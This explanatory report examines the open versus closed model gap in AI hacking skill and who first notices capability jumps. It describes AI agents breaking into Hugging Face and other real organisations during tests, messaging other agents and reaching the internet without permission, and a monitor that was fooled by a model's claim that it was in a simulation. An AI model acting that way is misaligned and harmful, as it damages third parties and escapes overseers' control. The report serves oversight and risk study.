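Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what such training could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, using a web browser, and at hacking puzzles, using coding tools. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" risk level in both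 areas. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They show what one skilled team could achieve in 2025, but OpenAI cannot recall the weights after release, and somebody may later find a better way to train them.

CAISI, the American institute, has done much of the public testing of Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and by 8 July CAISI had judged it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Both closed models were already public, so these tests gave no sign that open weights had produced a new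 jump.

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, caused more alarm. It became available as a service on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published hacking results that were much less impressive. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32% on *ExploitBench*, while the top American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models produced 20 on average. Anyone relying on the general ranking would have badly overestimated its skill at writing exploits.

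Forescout's tests show how much results can depend on the task. Only Opus 4.6 and an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, wrote working exploits for both of its practice programs. Forescout then asked the models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. Kimi K2.5 reported false flaws in all five runs, while Opus 4.6 found real ones in three, including one that Forescout's researchers had missed. The practice programs came from a public hacking game, so they were probably easier for both models than unfamiliar software.

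### Whether small open models could already do it

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, challenged Anthropic more directly. Within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws. If he was right, part of the supposed jump had already been available to anyone who downloaded those models.

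In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving models the code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models, most of them open-weight, found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only the larger gpt-oss model fully explained it. OpenAI had published that model eight months earlier, but someone would have had to suspect the code was faulty before asking the model about this flaw.

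The main objection to the test is that the models were shown where to look. Fort gave them the faulty function and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the kind of mistake to consider, while Anthropic's model had started with a whole program. Fort acknowledges this, and that his models only described possible attacks and never had to make one work.

The models also raised many false alarms. When Fort gave them the repaired FreeBSD code, most still reported a flaw at least once in three attempts. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right every time on both the faulty and the repaired code.

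*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, cites a stricter experiment by the company Semgrep. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open-weight models the files containing the two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. The essay adds that Schneier, who said many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos Preview, relied mainly on work by AISLE, a company he apparently advises.

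AISLE then tried a search with less guidance. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that has a cheap model read every file separately and then review its own findings. In repeated tests on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, the larger gpt-oss model found the flaw all three times and did not falsely report it after the repair. The smaller gpt-oss model found it twice.

For the full search, Fort ran a small closed model, GPT-5.4 nano, on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD and got hundreds of reports. He reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from AI coding assistants, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort also reported a 26-year-old memory error, which every open-weight model he tried found at least twice when given the right file.

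So open-weight models probably had some of the ability to find flaws before April 2026, and an outsider willing to build the right search program could have noticed it. AISLE doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again this way. It also didn't show that small models could write working exploits, where Mythos Preview's jump was clearest. Kimi K3, a far larger open-weight model, still couldn't complete an exploit on *ExploitBench* three months later.

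### How much warning a closed model gives

If open-weight models usually trail closed ones, a capability jump in a closed model is a warning about what anyone may soon be able to download. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix software before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards.

The record of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, partly supports this. Mythos Preview originally finished it in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model launched 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, finished it in one of ten. Anyone who took the April result seriously therefore had about three months to prepare before an open-weight model could complete the attack, even if less reliably.

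The most recent estimate of the general gap between closed and open-weight models is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. He measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

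Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a somewhat longer gap by comparing the length of tasks models could complete. The table lists these estimates alongside those of the two government institutes.

| Source and date | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro's general abilities | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
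| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores of the best public models | 93 days |

The gap may not be shrinking steadily. AISI says the gap in hacking skills was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July 2026. But *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed open models falling further behind. The two institutes measured different abilities, and GLM-5.2 came out after CAISI had tested DeepSeek. CAISI's later comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies a gap of about four months in cybersecurity, which agrees with AISI.

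Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 when the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its main ranking and kept more of the tests secret. Developers can train a model for tests they have seen, so the old ranking had probably overrated some models. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, and it is unclear whether that index has the same problem.

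An average gap is also a poor guide to the gap for any one skill. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a long gap may not leave enough time to fix flaws, because few of those Anthropic reported had known fixes by November.

### If an open-weight developer moves ahead

The warning disappears if the first model with a new ability has open weights. This could happen in a narrow skill even while closed models lead overall. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

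Open-weight developers may not lead for long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that copies another company's model will usually learn about a jump after the original developer does. But not all of the progress comes from copying, and a better training method could still put an open-weight developer ahead.

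According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the data and exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

That precaution may not be enough. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to general improvements in skills such as coding, and Moonshot wants to keep those skills. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

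Moonshot usually offers a model as a service before publishing its weights, which gives outsiders a little time. It planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 11 days after the service opened. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. If they had found a dangerous jump, they could have asked Moonshot to wait, but neither government has authority over a company in Beijing. China's government does, and in October it proposed export controls on some AI tools for writing malicious software and finding flaws.

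### If closed developers stay silent

The gap between a closed model and the open-weight model that matches it gives people time to prepare only if they hear about the closed model. Suppose a developer's staff use a new model for six weeks before its release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. Defenders have about five and a half months to prepare if they hear about the jump when internal use starts, and four if they hear at release. If the developer keeps both the model and its abilities secret, the open-weight model may be the first sign of the jump.

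A company may not be able to hide a jump for long if its rivals are close behind. GPT-5.5 appeared at about the same time as Mythos Preview, so people would probably have learned that such models were possible even if Anthropic had said nothing. Secrecy might slow down open-weight models, because competitors can't copy the outputs of a model they can't use. But if those competitors made the same advance independently, defenders would get no warning.

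If closed developers and their testers did not publish their findings, a careful open-weight developer would also find it harder to avoid extending the frontier in hacking. Moonshot, for example, can do so only if it knows roughly where that frontier is, and it has to rely largely on what they publish.

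## What the public record of discoveries leaves out

Anyone who counts which group noticed capability jumps first knows only what others have published, which is the same problem Moonshot has. Developers choose when to publish, and often wait for a product launch or a software fix. Academics mostly publish what worked. A team that spends a month failing to get a new ability out of a model rarely writes about it, so outside testers look more successful than they are. Attackers and intelligence agencies usually publish nothing.

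Counting only the discoveries that become public could distort the record of who noticed first. In an invented example, developers are first to notice 40 of 100 jumps, outside testers 20 and attackers 40. If the public eventually hears about half of the developers' discoveries, 90% of the testers' and 5% of the attackers', it will know of 20, 18 and 2. Attackers will seem to have been first in 5% of the jumps it knows about, when they were first in 40% of all jumps. Nobody can correct for this distortion in a real count, because the share of each group's discoveries that becomes public is unknown.

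### When companies catch attackers

The public usually learns what attackers have discovered only when a company catches them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity.

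Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers succeeded against only a few of their roughly 30 targets. Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen.

The attackers knew Claude could be used this way before Anthropic did, and Anthropic later made it public. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code before they turned it on their targets, so they must have had some idea of what it could do, though only they know when they worked that out. Anthropic may have known about the underlying ability first, because its own tests had shown hacking skills doubling in six months. It was surprised by how quickly people had put those skills to use on a large scale.

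Anthropic could catch the group because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had nothing to examine.

Google lacked such records in a case it published on 11 May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack through a zero-day flaw in a popular tool for administering computer systems. Google had high confidence that they had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was its own Gemini. Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

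Here too the attackers saw the capability first, and a company made it known. But Google did not identify the model, so we can't measure the lag from its release. The evidence also depended on the exploit looking machine-written. This was the first such case Google had identified, but probably not the first to occur. Heelan had published his results on AI-written exploits for an unknown flaw almost four months earlier, so the case was new only in showing that criminals had the ability.

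### Records that nobody had read

A developer can have a detailed record of an event without knowing it happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July and says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably between Monday and Wednesday. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but could not identify the model. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

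Hugging Face had used AI to pick out the warning signs, and it used AI again to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in at Hugging Face affected OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, at least three days after Hugging Face had detected the break-in. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were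 responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to understand what its agents were doing:

- On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in a hacking test. The staff on duty advised that they did not need to stop the test.
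- On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a previously unknown flaw to the software's maker the next day, and resumed its hacking tests the day after that.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff had seen much of the evidence but repaired each fault and moved on.

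Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents are not evidence of a new hacking skill. But they show that both the developer and the victim can miss a break-in, and a surprising ability could go unnoticed in a developer's records in the same way.

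The first search did not cover the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found that incident in August, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about six months. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

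There were too many transcripts for people to read, but AI systems can misread them. Anthropic later checked whether one of its new kinds of monitor would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the most serious of the three main ones, because the monitor accepted the model's written statement that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's staff had also been too trusting. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation they concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

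The dates of these disclosures partly reflect when people looked for incidents. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their announcements between 16 and 30 July, although one incident had happened in April. Without the first announcement, Anthropic might have searched much later.

### When two people find the same thing

If several people usually discover the same thing at about the same time, who was first matters less, and keeping the discovery secret gains little time. Researchers have measured how often this happens with software flaws, but the two main studies, both from 2017, reached quite different figures.

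*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws the group was still keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90-day period and about 40% for the whole 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 software flaws, nearly all of them serious, and found that different parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

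The studies' results differ partly because they compared different people. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group's secret collection of flaws with those the public had found. The group wanted flaws it could exploit, and may have used different methods from people who look for flaws to report. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported flaws to the same company and often used similar tools to find them. They also included many flaws that might be of little use to an attacker, some of which were probably easier to find.

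Both studies miss some rediscoveries. If a spy agency found one of the private group's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart could not count it. Herr and colleagues could see repeat reports only until the software's maker published a fix, because after that people have little reason to report the flaw. Even before then, makers don't always keep good records. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

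Herr and colleagues report that when someone leaked hacking tools belonging to the NSA, others had already discovered one of the five serious flaws the tools exploited. That is a rate of 20%, but five flaws are far too few to support a general estimate, and they may not have been typical of the NSA's secret collection.

Even at the higher estimates of rediscovery, a single flaw has a good chance of staying secret for a while. At Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate, outsiders have only about a 0.7% chance of finding and publishing a particular flaw within six weeks. But AI can find flaws by the thousand. In November 2026 Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported. If others rediscovered the remaining 4,458 at that yearly rate, they would find about 260 in a year, or about 980 at the Android rate.

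Shared AI models may raise these rates. Both studies note that people who use the same tools or techniques are more likely to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two teams each find ten. If their methods are unrelated, they will have about one flaw in common on average. If both use the same model, and it can find only 20 particular flaws, they will have about five in common. Fort's experiments, in which many different models recognised the same FreeBSD flaw, suggest that even different models may find many of the same flaws.

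But AI could also lower the proportion of flaws that two people find. A flaw that a model finds in one run out of a thousand may be known only to whoever paid for the thousand runs. Better models may find so many new flaws that the shared ones make up a smaller share of the total. The 2017 figures are too old to settle whether AI raises or lowers the proportion.

Nobody has comparable figures for the abilities of AI models, but several examples suggest that rediscovery is common. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared at about the same time as Mythos Preview, the two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and academics probably discovered step-by-step prompting without help from the AI Dungeon players. Developers who train similar models on similar material may often arrive at the same ability within months of each other. However, these examples are a biased sample, because the public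 learns of a rediscovery only if it hears about both finders.

### How to make a fair count

A fair count would need a rule for choosing cases, fixed before the researcher finds out who was first. For example, the researcher could test every model that the five largest developers trained in a given year on a fixed list of abilities, and include each ability on which a model beat its predecessor by a set margin. Jumps that attracted no attention would then count as much as famous ones. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If other developers did the same for capabilities, their publications would be a better sample.

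For each case, the researcher would record all five dates, from when the model first existed to when the public learned of the capability. The researcher would also need to record who told the public in a separate column, because people tend to credit whoever makes the announcement with the discovery.

Some discovery dates will be unknown. Leaving out those cases would favour developers, who keep the best records. A researcher could instead write down the earliest and latest possible dates and name someone as first only if the order is the same for every date in that range.

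Some jumps will still be secret when the count ends. Ablon and Bogart had this problem with flaws the public didn't yet know about, and they used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, to handle it. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers keep the case and record that the patient survived for at least that long.

Suppose an auditor with confidential access learns of ten jumps. Six became public after two months, and four are still secret after twelve. Counting only the six would give an average of two months of secrecy. If the chance of disclosure is the same every month, a better estimate is the total months of secrecy for all ten divided by the number of disclosures, or (6 × 2 + 4 × 12) / 6 = 10 months.

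The method assumes that the cases still secret are otherwise like the rest. That is doubtful here, because companies and agencies have the strongest reasons to hide the most dangerous abilities. The method also can't account for abilities that nobody has noticed.

The table applies the rules about dates and credit to three cases, chosen because they are well documented. They therefore can't show how often each group is first to notice a capability jump.

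| | Exploit writing by Mythos Preview | Spying with Claude Code | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exists | By 24 February 2026 | Before mid-September 2025 | Apparently by June 2026 |
| Someone sees the ability | Anthropic, probably late February | Attackers, before mid-September | OpenAI, partly, by 27 June |
| Someone recognises a jump | Anthropic, by 26 March | Probably the attackers, date unknown | OpenAI, partly, by 6 July; Hugging Face, by 16 July |
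| Someone who can act learns | US officials, before 7 April | Victims and authorities, September | A software maker, 6 July; law enforcement, by 16 July |
| The public learns | 26 March | 13 November | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Who told the public | Outsiders who found leaked files | Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| First, judging by the announcement | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hugging Face |
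| First, judging by the dates | Anthropic | Attackers | Depends on the ability |

The conclusion about who noticed first stays the same for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic did not choose when the public first heard about the model, but it changes for the spying campaign. The dates when the attackers used Claude Code are unknown, but they must have used it before Anthropic could detect them, so they were the first to see this use of it.

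Who noticed first in the Hugging Face case depends on which ability counts as the jump. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had strong evidence that AI could find and exploit an unknown flaw without human help, and they reported the flaw the next day. But Hugging Face was the first to recognise that AI could carry an attack through to a real company's systems.

Someone would need access to developers' private records to fill in the earlier dates for many more cases. METR has similar access for Anthropic's four incidents. Its agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Nobody can make such an agreement with attackers, and intelligence agencies have little reason to offer one.
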